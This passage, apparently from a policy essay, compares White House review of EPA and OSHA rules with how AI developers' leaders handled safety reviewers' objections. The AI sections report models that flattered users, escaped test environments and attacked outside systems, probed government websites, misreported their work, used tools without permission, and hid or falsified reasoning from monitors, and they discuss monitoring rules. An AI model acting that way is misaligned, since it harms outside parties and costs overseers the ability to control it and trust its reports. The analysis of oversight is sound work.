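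Surveys suggest that much of the political pressure on scientists comes from inside their own agency. In 2007 the Union of Concerned Scientists surveyed EPA's scientists. The group is an advocacy organization that has accused OMB of manipulating evidence on deaths from ozone. Of the 1,586 scientists who replied, nearly 100, or about 6%, called OMB interference a major hindrance. But 889 reported some political pressure in the previous five years, and nearly 400 said they had seen EPA's own policymakers misrepresent scientists' work (Cannon 2011, *Respecting EPA*). Scientists with a complaint were probably more likely to reply, so the true proportions may be lower.

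### Heinzerling's account from inside EPA

Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown, advised EPA's head on climate policy in 2009 and then ran the agency's policy office until the end of 2010. Sunstein led OIRA for much of that time, and the two disagree about what it did.

In *Inside EPA*, Heinzerling writes that it was often hard to tell who made the final decision on an important rule. An objection could have come from the White House chief of staff, another department or OIRA's own career staff. She once drafted a public notice that EPA and OIRA had reached an impasse, because she believed Clinton's order required one. She told ProPublica that OIRA instructed her "in no uncertain terms" not to release it.

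Clinton's order allows an agency's head to request more time for a review. Heinzerling reports that, in practice, OIRA asks the agency to make the request and the agency agrees. In her abstract, reproduced in Administrative Law Matters' *Keeping a Close Eye on the Tsar*, she concludes that meaningful deadlines no longer exist.

Heinzerling, a long-standing critic of cost-benefit analysis, saw the process from one agency under one president. Sunstein, one of the method's best-known supporters, was defending his own office. But his memoir supports her on one important point, because it describes more power than an office that mainly gathers information would need. The Center for Effective Government, which has criticised OIRA, drew attention to passages in which he recalls having the authority to refuse members of the Cabinet and to make sure that some rules "never saw the light of day".

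Earlier officials also described a hidden process. For *Inside the Administrative State*, Bressman and Vandenbergh interviewed the top political officials who served at EPA from 1989 to 2001, under one Republican and one Democratic president. Of those who answered, 97% said the public could see White House involvement only somewhat or not at all.

### The ozone standard

Ozone near the ground is a main component of smog and damages lungs and plants. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to review its ozone limits every five years with advice from the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, a panel of outside scientists. In 2006 the panel unanimously recommended a health limit of between 60 and 70 parts per billion. In March 2008 the Bush administration's EPA set the limit at 75.

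EPA had also planned a separate limit to protect plants, as the panel had advised, but President Bush personally decided against it. EPA had defended its plan in writing, and both that defense and the President's role became public. *Science Decider in Chief*, by NRDC, an environmental group that opposed the decision, called such open disclosure of a president's involvement unprecedented. The panel's former chair, Rogene Henderson, told Congress that "willful ignorance triumphed over sound science". In 2013 a federal appeals court upheld the health limit but found that EPA had not properly justified the limit it adopted for plants.

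By then President Obama had overruled EPA too. Lisa Jackson, who led the agency in his first term, reopened the 2008 decision and proposed a health limit within the panel's range in January 2010. In July 2011 she sent OIRA a final rule that set the limit at 70. On 2 September Obama told her to withdraw the rule, and Sunstein returned it with a letter.

Sunstein gave three main reasons:

- The next regular review was due in 2013, so states might have had to start carrying out a limit that was about to change.
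- Jackson's rule relied on a 2006 review of the science, which EPA was already updating.
- The President wanted to minimise regulatory costs and burdens, "particularly in this economically challenging time".

The first two reasons are respectable, since Jackson had no legal duty to finish the rule early and waiting for newer evidence can be sensible. The third is much harder to defend, because the Supreme Court held unanimously in 2001 that EPA may not consider costs when it sets these limits. EPA estimated that a limit of 70 would cost $19 billion to $25 billion a year and bring benefits of $13 billion to $37 billion. A generalist could have decided either way on those figures, but Congress had told the decision-maker not to consider them.

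EPA missed its 2013 deadline for the next review, environmental groups sued, and a court ordered it to finish by October 2015. EPA then set the health limit at 70, the figure Jackson had chosen four years earlier. Obama could not have known in 2011 that newer research would lead to the same limit, but his decision delayed that limit by four years. The harm to health is hard to calculate because states would have had years to comply with either rule.

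Obama's decision was much more open than most of OIRA's work. A named leader overruled the agency in public, gave reasons and left its scientific findings intact. In *A Pen, a Phone, and the U.S. Code* (2014), Heinzerling points out that this was the only rule the Obama administration had publicly rejected with a written explanation. She doubts it was the only one the White House had stopped.

### Do agencies propose fewer rules?

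In Aghion and Tirole's model, experts have less reason to investigate if they expect a superior to overrule them. Heinzerling saw something similar at EPA, where she recalls that the first question about a creative idea for protecting the environment was "Will this get past OIRA?" Curtis Copeland, then at the Congressional Research Service, reported in 2009 that some agencies left out provisions they expected OIRA to dislike.

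The best test with a large data set is Acs and Cameron's *Does White House Regulatory Review Produce a Chilling Effect* (2013), which covers 18 executive agencies and seven independent commissions from 1995 to 2010. It counts the new rules each one started during each two-year Congress, separating "economically significant" rules, mostly those that would cost at least $100 million a year, from smaller ones. It measures how closely OIRA watched an agency by the share of the agency's major rules that OIRA reviewed at least once.

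Simply comparing presidents would be misleading, because a president who wants less regulation can both tell OIRA to be tougher and appoint agency heads who propose less. To separate the two effects, Acs and Cameron used the independent commissions, whose members the president appointed but whose rules OIRA did not then review. Appointments were the more likely cause if output fell at the commissions as well, and OIRA review was the more likely cause if output fell only at the agencies it reviewed.

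They found no clear evidence that OIRA review discouraged agencies from starting rules. Under George W. Bush, OIRA reviewed liberal agencies such as EPA especially heavily, but those agencies did not start fewer economically significant rules as a result. All agencies started fewer of the smaller rules under Bush, including the commissions, whose rules OIRA did not review. This suggests that his appointees, rather than OIRA, caused the decline.

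These results don't rule out a chilling effect, because the estimate for costly rules is very imprecise. It was negative (−1.83, with a standard error of 2.05), as expected if there were a chilling effect, but the 95% range of roughly −5.9 to +2.2 is compatible with a large drop in rules, no change or an increase. The data were sparse because an agency started only about two such rules per Congress on average.

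The method would also miss a constant effect. Acs and Cameron allowed each agency its own normal level of output, so if fear of OIRA had reduced EPA's output equally under every president, the method would treat the reduced level as normal for EPA.

Counting rules also doesn't capture changes in their content. As Acs and Cameron point out, an agency that cut a rule's cost from $500 million to $300 million without losing any benefits would still have produced one rule. The count would also be the same if an agency dropped the most protective provision because it expected OIRA to object, as Copeland described. Acs and Cameron also didn't measure how much research the agencies did, although the effort model is about research.

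### Splitting and relabelling rules

Agencies may also avoid review by estimating a rule's cost at just under $100 million, dividing one large rule into several small ones, or issuing informal guidance instead of a rule. This could weaken expertise even if the agency gets its way, because specialists would design rules to avoid review rather than to work well.

In the 1980s, the Department of Health and Human Services proposed requiring clinics that provided abortions to be separate from federally funded programmes. Critics argued that the change would cost enough to require a full economic analysis. The department replaced its fixed requirement with a vague test based on all the circumstances, then argued that the cost was too speculative to estimate. According to *OIRA Avoidance* (2011), a student note in the Harvard Law Review, the department appears to have escaped review this way.

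The note compares agencies' first and later descriptions of rules that OIRA reviewed from 2000 to 2010. Of 78 EPA rules, 16 (about 21%) moved into the economically significant category after EPA had first put them in a lower category or left the question open. Those rules would otherwise have escaped review. The same happened to three of ten rules from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and four of 22 from the Department of the Interior.

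These changes could reflect attempts at avoidance, but agencies also revise rules as they write them, and early cost estimates are often rough. OIRA moved only five EPA rules in the other direction, but this is weak evidence that EPA misclassified rules on purpose, because the sample came from a list of reviews of economically significant rules and so was bound to include more rules that had moved up than down. The sample also contains only rules that OIRA caught, so it misses any successful evasion.

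Two former heads of OIRA, interviewed for the note, disagreed about the motive. Donald Arbuckle, who spent much of his career there, thought agencies acted strategically and that EPA was especially good at it. Sally Katzen, who led the office under Clinton, saw mostly mistakes and honest disagreements. She once learned from the Washington Post that the Department of Agriculture was planning an expensive rule on meat labels. She told the department to withdraw the rule or send it to OIRA, and it promptly sent a draft.

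Larger data sets provide little evidence that agencies widely avoid review. If agencies were splitting rules to avoid it, those under heavy review should start fewer costly rules and more small ones. Acs and Cameron found an increase in small rules but no clear fall in costly ones. The increase shrank by about half and was no longer statistically significant when they excluded rules with legal deadlines or the agencies that write the most rules.

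Mendelson and Wiener (2013), in *Evaluating Responses to Agency Evasion of OIRA*, cite a study that found exaggerated claims about how often agencies use guidance documents to get around public comment. They also expect agencies to avoid crude tricks because agencies deal with OIRA repeatedly. But they acknowledge that evasion, even if rare, may affect a few very important rules.

### Whose objections prevail

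The case for letting leaders overrule specialists depends partly on whom the leaders listen to. Heinzerling cites a 2011 report by the Center for Progressive Reform, which found that industry representatives had outnumbered public-interest ones by about five to one at OIRA's meetings over the previous decade. OIRA will meet anyone who asks, so the imbalance may only reflect who has the money and motivation to attend.

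It matters more whether the meetings change the rules. Haeder and Yackee studied this in *Influence and the Administrative Process* (2015), using more than 1,500 rules that OIRA had reviewed. They found that lobbying was associated with more change. Change was also more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public-interest groups did.

The study's statistical model accounts for differences between lobbied rules and other rules, but it can't fully separate persuasion from good judgement about where to lobby. A trade association may ask for a meeting because it already knows that OIRA has doubts about a rule. Business groups may also bring better information about costs, which OIRA ought to respond to.

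FedEx, UPS and other air-freight companies argued that the extra labour costs of the rule on pilots' rest would far exceed the value of the pilots and aircraft lost in crashes caused by fatigue. OIRA then persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration to exempt cargo pilots. A careful economist might have recommended the exemption without meeting the companies, and OIRA doesn't publish enough about its reasoning for outsiders to know whether the meetings made a difference.

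Lobbyists can also reach OIRA through other parts of the government. A Bush order gave the Small Business Administration a privileged role in review. Heinzerling describes emails, released under freedom-of-information law, that show trade groups' talking points reaching that agency's comments on rules and then the outcome of OIRA's review. This weakens Sunstein's defence that OIRA passes on the knowledge of other departments, because a department's comment may have started with a lobbyist.

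OIRA also considers political risk. John Morrall, its deputy administrator for almost 30 years until 2008, told ProPublica that science and cost-benefit analysis might support each of several rules separately, but that approving all of them could devastate an industry and be "bad in an election". Weighing the combined burden on an industry is a legitimate job for a generalist, and no single agency can easily do it. Weighing the effect on an election is harder to justify, especially when voters never hear about the decision.

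### Years of delay

OIRA's reviews took an average of 50 days from 1994 to 2011, according to figures Heinzerling cites from Copeland's study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies government procedure. The average rose to 79 days in 2012 and 140 days in the first half of 2013. In February 2014, 58 of the 114 rules at OIRA had been there more than 90 days.

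Sunstein attributes long delays mainly to unresolved concerns in other departments. EPA staff told Copeland that the delays of 2011 to 2013 had a different cause: officials had told agencies, never in writing, to hold back rules before the 2012 election unless they were absolutely necessary or clearly uncontroversial. Each explanation may be true of some rules, but the need to collect technical comments from other departments cannot explain an instruction tied to an election.

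One such rule limited workers' exposure to silica, a dust from mining, fracking and cement-making that scars the lungs. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sent its proposal to OIRA in February 2011 and predicted that the rule would save 700 lives a year. OIRA held it for two and a half years, meeting industry representatives nine times, unions once and health advocates once. OSHA issued the final rule in 2016.

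If OIRA had finished its review in 90 days and every later step had taken as long as it did, the silica rule would have arrived about 27 months earlier. OSHA predicted that the rule would save 700 lives a year, though industry disputed this. By OSHA's estimate, the delay would account for almost 1,600 deaths, spread over decades because silica diseases develop slowly.

In the earlier example of a rule that lasts ten years, a review of typical length made up for the delay if it made the rule about 2% more effective. A review lasting two and a half years would have to make the rule a third more effective. The known changes to the silica rule seem to have weakened it. According to Wagner, they apparently raised the exposure level at which workers qualify for medical checks and made the checks less frequent.

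The silica review was an extreme case from an unusually slow period, so it is a poor guide to OIRA's normal work. Delaying a harmful or wasteful rule also does some good. But an office that can hold a rule indefinitely can defeat it without refuting the case for it, which matters most when specialists are trying to prevent a continuing harm.

### Harm from the power and harm from secrecy

Disclosure would not have prevented some of this harm. The public knew that Bush had rejected the separate ozone limit for plants and that Obama had withdrawn Jackson's rule. OIRA's website showed how long rules had been under review, but many were still held up. Disclosure let critics object, but the White House could still overrule agencies or delay their rules.

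Secrecy explains more of the damage to the scientific record. If OIRA had to publish its comments under its own name and leave EPA's findings as written, a president could still choose a weaker limit on power-plant pollution. But readers would know that EPA's scientists had advised against ponds and that someone else had decided to allow them. Wagner recommends a similar approach, with protected stages for scientific work and other stages where political officials can openly argue about policy.

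It is less clear whether openness would reduce a chilling effect. A toxicologist who expects to be overruled has little reason to spend two years on a proposal, even if the decision will be public. But leaders might overrule specialists less often if they had to do it publicly, and that would give the toxicologist more reason to try.

None of these studies separates the effect of OIRA's power to press for changes from the effect of secrecy. Acs and Cameron measured how much OIRA reviewed, Wagner examined what changed, and Haeder and Yackee looked at who had lobbied, but in all three studies OIRA could both press for changes and hide them.

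The closest thing to an experiment came in 2009, when EPA Administrator Lisa Jackson changed how the agency assesses toxic chemicals. Until then, OIRA had managed other agencies' comments on the assessments and kept them confidential. Jackson put EPA in charge and required written comments to go on the public record. OIRA still participated actively even though written comments were now public. Because Jackson made both changes at once, any improvement in the assessments could have come from either.

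A better study would compare agencies that OIRA has equal power to overrule but that disclose different shares of its changes. The researchers would need the complete drafts, including those from before formal review, because the public record may be incomplete. Suppose OIRA makes 40 changes to a rule at each of two agencies, and one agency discloses all 40 while the other discloses ten. Anyone relying on the public record would conclude that OIRA had interfered four times as much with the more open agency.

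## What happened when reviewers at AI developers objected

OpenAI and Anthropic have not promised to publish a record of their reviewers' objections comparable to OIRA's public log of the rules it reviews. The known cases therefore come from company announcements, leaked messages and people who resigned. Most of the well-documented ones concern OpenAI. Its leaders went ahead despite objections in some cases and held back in others, and it is often hard to tell which leader decided.

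### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Before OpenAI updates a model in ChatGPT, experienced model designers talk to the new version to get a feel for how it behaves. In April 2025, some of them thought an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model "felt" slightly off. They were mainly concerned about its tone and style. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, although staff had been discussing that risk for a while.

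Automated tests found little wrong with the update. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', and the group seemed to like it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company then had to decide whether to hold the update back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users. It did not name the person who made the decision.

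The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. It published its account on 2 May and called the launch "the wrong call".

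The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because it measured whether users liked the answers, which favours a model that has learned to please them. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, and OpenAI believes this helped to weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so the designers' vague impression was the best warning it had.

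The software developer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and A/B results "overrule those vibe checks". Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* also treats the testers' comments as a sign that the release was premature, but it records other explanations from OpenAI's staff that could also be true. One model designer blamed unintended effects of the instructions the update launched with. The head of model behaviour said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback from users.

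This was an override only in a weak sense, because OpenAI's account doesn't say that the testers recommended against launching. Like Boisjoly before the Challenger launch, they sensed that something was wrong but couldn't measure it. A rule requiring leaders to answer formal objections in writing might not have helped, since a vaguely uneasy tester may never file one.

OpenAI did change its process, promising to treat hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. Until then, its tests for these behaviours had mostly tracked progress and had not directly blocked launches.

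### The emails before the Hugging Face breach

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the company's models breached Hugging Face in July 2026. They worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, either to learn how capable they were or to keep them secure. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

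The employees say OpenAI took no extra precautions. Its models later escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations. The public learned of the warning on 29 September, after reporters saw the emails and the employees spoke to them without authorisation.

It is unclear who made the decision. 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Times story, adds that employees said OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily decisions about security, with Altman less involved. That doesn't establish that Brockman or Stuckey answered the emails.

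The reporters read the messages, which is strong evidence that the warning took place. It is less clear whether following it would have prevented the breach. OpenAI has said that monitoring was lacking because it underestimated what the model could do. The reporters' account and OpenAI's may both be right, since executives who underestimated a model would see little reason to delay its tests. But the mistake is harder to excuse if employees had told them that the monitoring was too weak to gauge the model's abilities.

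OpenAI's later changes also support the employees. In its August announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that it had mainly monitored internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. It then required monitoring for all tests in which its more capable models use tools.

The emails were about how OpenAI ran its tests, not a proposal to release a model. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group's role is clearest once test results are ready, and by then the harm here had already happened. These two employees would have needed the power to stop a test rather than a right to block releases.

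According to five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), other OpenAI employees had been taking security concerns to top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. These employees argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could easily obtain sensitive information. For example, OpenAI kept most of its code in one place, so anyone with access to it could see the details of many projects. Some employees concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

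OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, keeps much of its most sensitive work separate, and does not store model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, in the shared code. One of the sources said that a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August 2026. The timing suggests that leaders acted because of the breach rather than the complaints, but nobody has published what the board did with the complaints.

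### The dispute over the Critical threshold

In February 2026, outside safety experts complained that OpenAI had left out safeguards against misalignment for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI answered that its framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods ("long-range autonomy"), and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability.

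The argument resumed after the Hugging Face breach. The models involved had reportedly worked alone for days. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already passed its own red lines*, quotes Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, asking where the safeguards were now. Johnson also thought a plain reading of the framework put the models at the Critical level, where OpenAI had promised to halt development. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, read the framework the same way.

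Johnson conceded that the wording left room for doubt. The framework refers to previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the ones the models exploited might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not say whether it considered the models Critical. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and that its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review. Thirteen days after Nolan's article, it announced it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model that had no part in the breach.

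The critics had not seen OpenAI's test results, and the behaviour of the July models doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong about an earlier model in February. But a stricter reading would have burdened OpenAI in both disputes, and OpenAI also made the final decision about what its rules meant. Leaders who can decide what a rule means may never have to reject a reviewer's finding.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

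It is hard to identify who objected before OpenAI slowed down that summer. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quoted a source who described "a lot of real concern internally right now from researchers". The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI has not said who made the decision.

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Much of the work on Astra also stopped until staff could move it to more secure systems, with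 priority given to safety research. OpenAI said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Altman explained that OpenAI had always said it would act if its models' abilities were outstripping its safety work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that he also told a newsletter that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Four days earlier, Anthropic had taken the opposite position, saying that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Both companies could have been right, because their models and safeguards differed, but neither published enough about its reviewers' views for outsiders to judge whether they were.

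Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign and argued that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, but that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already left. If Freedman is right, reviewers without a veto still have some power over leaders who can't easily replace them. That power is greatest when many people are ready to resign at once, and much smaller when only one specialist is worried.

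OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. The company at first let only trusted testers use the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported.

### The circular condition for resuming work

Some safety researchers object that OpenAI's condition for resuming work on a Critical model is circular. The condition requires safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but OpenAI had not published such a standard before it needed one. It could therefore end the halt by writing the standard and then deciding that it had met it. Even if the Safety and Security Committee oversaw every step, it could have no independent standard to compare the safeguards with.

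An earlier restart illustrates the problem. In July, OpenAI disclosed that it had suspended internal use of a model designed for long tasks after the model got around its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Staff replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new monitoring in place. The monitoring caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be low in severity. The company then restored limited access.

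A small set of replays is weak evidence that monitoring works. A monitor that misses 9.5% of bad actions would still have a 5% chance of catching every one in 30 replays (0.905^30 ≈ 0.05). OpenAI would need about 300 replays without a miss to rule out a 1% miss rate with the same confidence. Even that would not show how well the monitoring would work on a more capable model that misbehaved in new ways.

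A condition would not be circular if the company set it before seeing the results. OpenAI might have announced that Astra would stay on hold until the monitoring had caught every severe action in 300 replays and outside testers had tried for two weeks to get past it and failed. A standard written in 2025 might have required the wrong safeguards, because nobody knew then exactly what a Critical model would be able to do. But OpenAI had more than three weeks between its first warning about Astra and its final assessment, and it could have used that time to publish a standard before judging the model. It instead announced the standard and its judgment together.

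### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

OpenAI adopted one rule in August that makes stopping the default. Automated detectors monitor a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

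eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the process as halting immediately once the time runs out. OpenAI's own wording is weaker, because "expected to pause" means that somebody still has to do it. The full delay can also be longer than half an hour. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system noticing something, so a dangerous process could run for about an hour before anyone stopped it.

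The rule reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced by requiring people who want to continue to prove that the model isn't doing harm. This makes sense when a pause does much less harm than a breach. If pausing a run does a thousandth as much harm as a breach, it is worth pausing whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds 0.1%.

The same default would be much harder to apply to releases. Staff can restart a training run the same afternoon, but a company that cancels a launch may disappoint customers for weeks. OpenAI's framework therefore has the opposite default for releases, so leaders don't have to wait for the advisory group.

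The rule also depends on the people who apply it. The research team helps judge whether the alert is false, even though it may want its run to continue. OpenAI has not specified who can restart an activity after a pause, or whether an executive may order the teams to carry on. The rule works only if the detectors notice the problem. Within those limits, it lets staff stop an activity without first persuading an executive, which the framework doesn't allow reviewers of a release to do.

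### The withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 25 September OpenAI paused the training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a condition that also left OpenAI to judge its own readiness.

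Three days later OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that was almost ready for customers. Its researchers had raised concerns about the model during internal tests, according to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to continue without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

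Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". As with the August pause, the public explanation doesn't make clear who made the final decision. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 28 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

This is the clearest known case in which researchers' objections stopped a release at a leading developer. The leaders seem to have agreed with the researchers, so it was not an override. The decision may also be a late result of the GPT-4o episode. In 2025, OpenAI promised to treat deception, among other behaviours, as a reason to block a launch. Before then, it would mostly have recorded a poor deception score in a progress chart. OpenAI has not said whether that promise influenced the decision.

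The withdrawal probably hurt OpenAI less than it might have. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before. Customers therefore had recent models to use, and GPT-6.2 Astra arrived on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. OpenAI also faced political pressure to look careful. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) notes that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the following day. Leaders would find it harder to accept an objection to a model with no substitute just before a rival's launch.

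### Two accounts of the Preparedness team

Leaders can also weaken review by reorganising the reviewers. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. The breach had become public days earlier. According to the newspaper, OpenAI divided the team's work by subject among senior staff in existing teams and described the change as streamlining.

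OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team. A spokesperson told The Next Web that the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story. OpenAI and the newspaper agree that senior people in different areas now handle different risks, but disagree about whether those people still form a team. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the work for about five months, moved to work on the risks of AI that improves itself.

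The new arrangement may leave nobody below Jain who sees all the risks together, and it puts some of the people who judge a model inside the teams that build it. Jan Leike, who ran an earlier OpenAI safety team and resigned in 2024, told the Financial Times that the company was neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". OpenAI had already closed Leike's former team and another that worked on readiness for advanced AI. In February 2026 it also closed its mission alignment team, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026).

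There is a reasonable case for spreading the work, however. Staff may send warnings to a central safety team and then forget them, while a specialist who sits with the engineers can get a problem fixed. Many security organisations have made the same change for that reason.

The little evidence since then is mixed. Researchers' objections still stopped GPT-6.1 Astra two months later, so the reorganisation had not silenced everyone. But those objections were about honesty and permissions, not the biological and cyber dangers that the Preparedness team had assessed. The Next Web suggested watching whether OpenAI announced its next pause or someone else discovered it. OpenAI announced the September training pause itself, but the public first learned of GPT-6.1 Astra's withdrawal from a newspaper.

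### Staff who doubt that the strongest models can be released

In November, Mills described a disagreement that had not yet led anyone to overrule reviewers. More than two dozen sources told her that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The models had proved difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Researchers also said the most advanced models could hide their reasoning or invent a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

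The employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problem was fixable, some wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. People with direct knowledge of the models told Mills they feared executives would put profit before safety, and several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. No leader had yet ordered a release against the employees' advice.

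OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had already delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. It also objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face breach supports this point, since it happened during an internal test. Six days after Mills's article, news broke that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. The article may not have caused the pause, since Anthropic's leaders may already have been planning it.

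Some objections become public only when people leave. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press but "express fear privately" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Hubinger, who still worked there, publicly agreed with him. According to Fortune, another researcher, Marks, said that more senior employees were more worried, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

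These researchers objected to the whole race, so no executive could resolve their objection with a single decision. But if their description is accurate, it suggests that some leaders agree with their reviewers about the danger and go ahead for other reasons.

### Why the known cases are not a fair sample

凤凰网 reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models got out of test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. Such an incident shows that a safeguard failed, but not whether anyone had warned about it. The Hugging Face breach looked like a simple underestimate for two months, until the emails leaked. Similar emails may or may not exist behind incidents at other companies. These cases therefore don't show that OpenAI overrules its reviewers more often than Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI does. OpenAI may only have had more reporters looking into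 it and more former employees willing to talk to them.

Leaks usually come from people who lost the argument. A reviewer who persuades the chief executive to delay a launch has no reason to call a journalist, and neither does an executive whose override turned out well. The executives in the Times story may have had a better argument than the release schedule, but readers know their reply mainly from people who disagreed with it. Company announcements have the opposite bias, because a developer about to sell shares or meet the president has good reason to publicise its caution.

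Companies sometimes withhold models for reasons other than caution. In August, Anthropic disclosed a model it called Model 2, which its staff used heavily but which it had no plans to release. The company told Axios that it routinely trains experimental versions it never intends to sell (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Departures can also have various causes. The Next Web reported in August that Business Insider had counted twelve executives leaving OpenAI in 2026, but one executive stepped back that summer for health reasons and another left to start something new.

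An invented example shows how these biases can make overrides look both rarer and more dangerous than they are. Suppose leaders and reviewers disagree 100 times, and the leaders override the reviewers in half of the cases. Five of the 50 overrides end badly, and four of those become public. Only two of the 45 that end well become public. The public then knows of six overrides, two-thirds of which ended badly, although the true share is 10%. Suppose the companies also announce 15 of the 50 cases in which leaders gave way. Leaders will then seem to have accepted their reviewers' advice in 15 of 21 known disagreements, or about 70%, when they really accepted it in half.

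The known cases are a poor guide to how often leaders overrule reviewers or how often they are wrong to do so, but they are better evidence of what can happen, even if they aren't typical. OpenAI has put a release schedule ahead of a warning about monitoring, and good scores ahead of an expert's suspicion that proved correct. Researchers have also stopped a nearly finished model.

Even a complete list would reveal almost no cases in which a company was wrong to hold back a model. OpenAI learned within days that it had been wrong to launch the GPT-4o update, but it may never find out whether it was wrong to withdraw GPT-6.1 Astra, because no customer ever used the model.

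## How far evidence from government carries over to companies

OIRA and an AI developer's leaders can both overrule specialists, but usually with opposite effects. OIRA delays or weakens something an agency's specialists want to do, such as limiting workers' exposure to silica, while a chief executive goes ahead with something the safety reviewers want to delay. OIRA's record is therefore a good guide to some questions about AI developers but misleading on others. Banks are a closer match, because their risk managers try to restrain colleagues who make money by taking risks. Economists have studied how well this restraint worked before and after the 2008 financial crisis.

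### Why a delay can add risk or remove it

Delaying a safeguard adds risk, while delaying the release of a dangerous product reduces it. Suppose a chemical already in use has a 2% chance of causing a disaster in any month. If OIRA spends three months holding up a rule that would ban it, the public faces about a 6% chance of disaster (1 − 0.98³) that the rule would have prevented. If an AI model awaiting release would pose the same monthly risk, a three-month hold spares the public that 6% chance.

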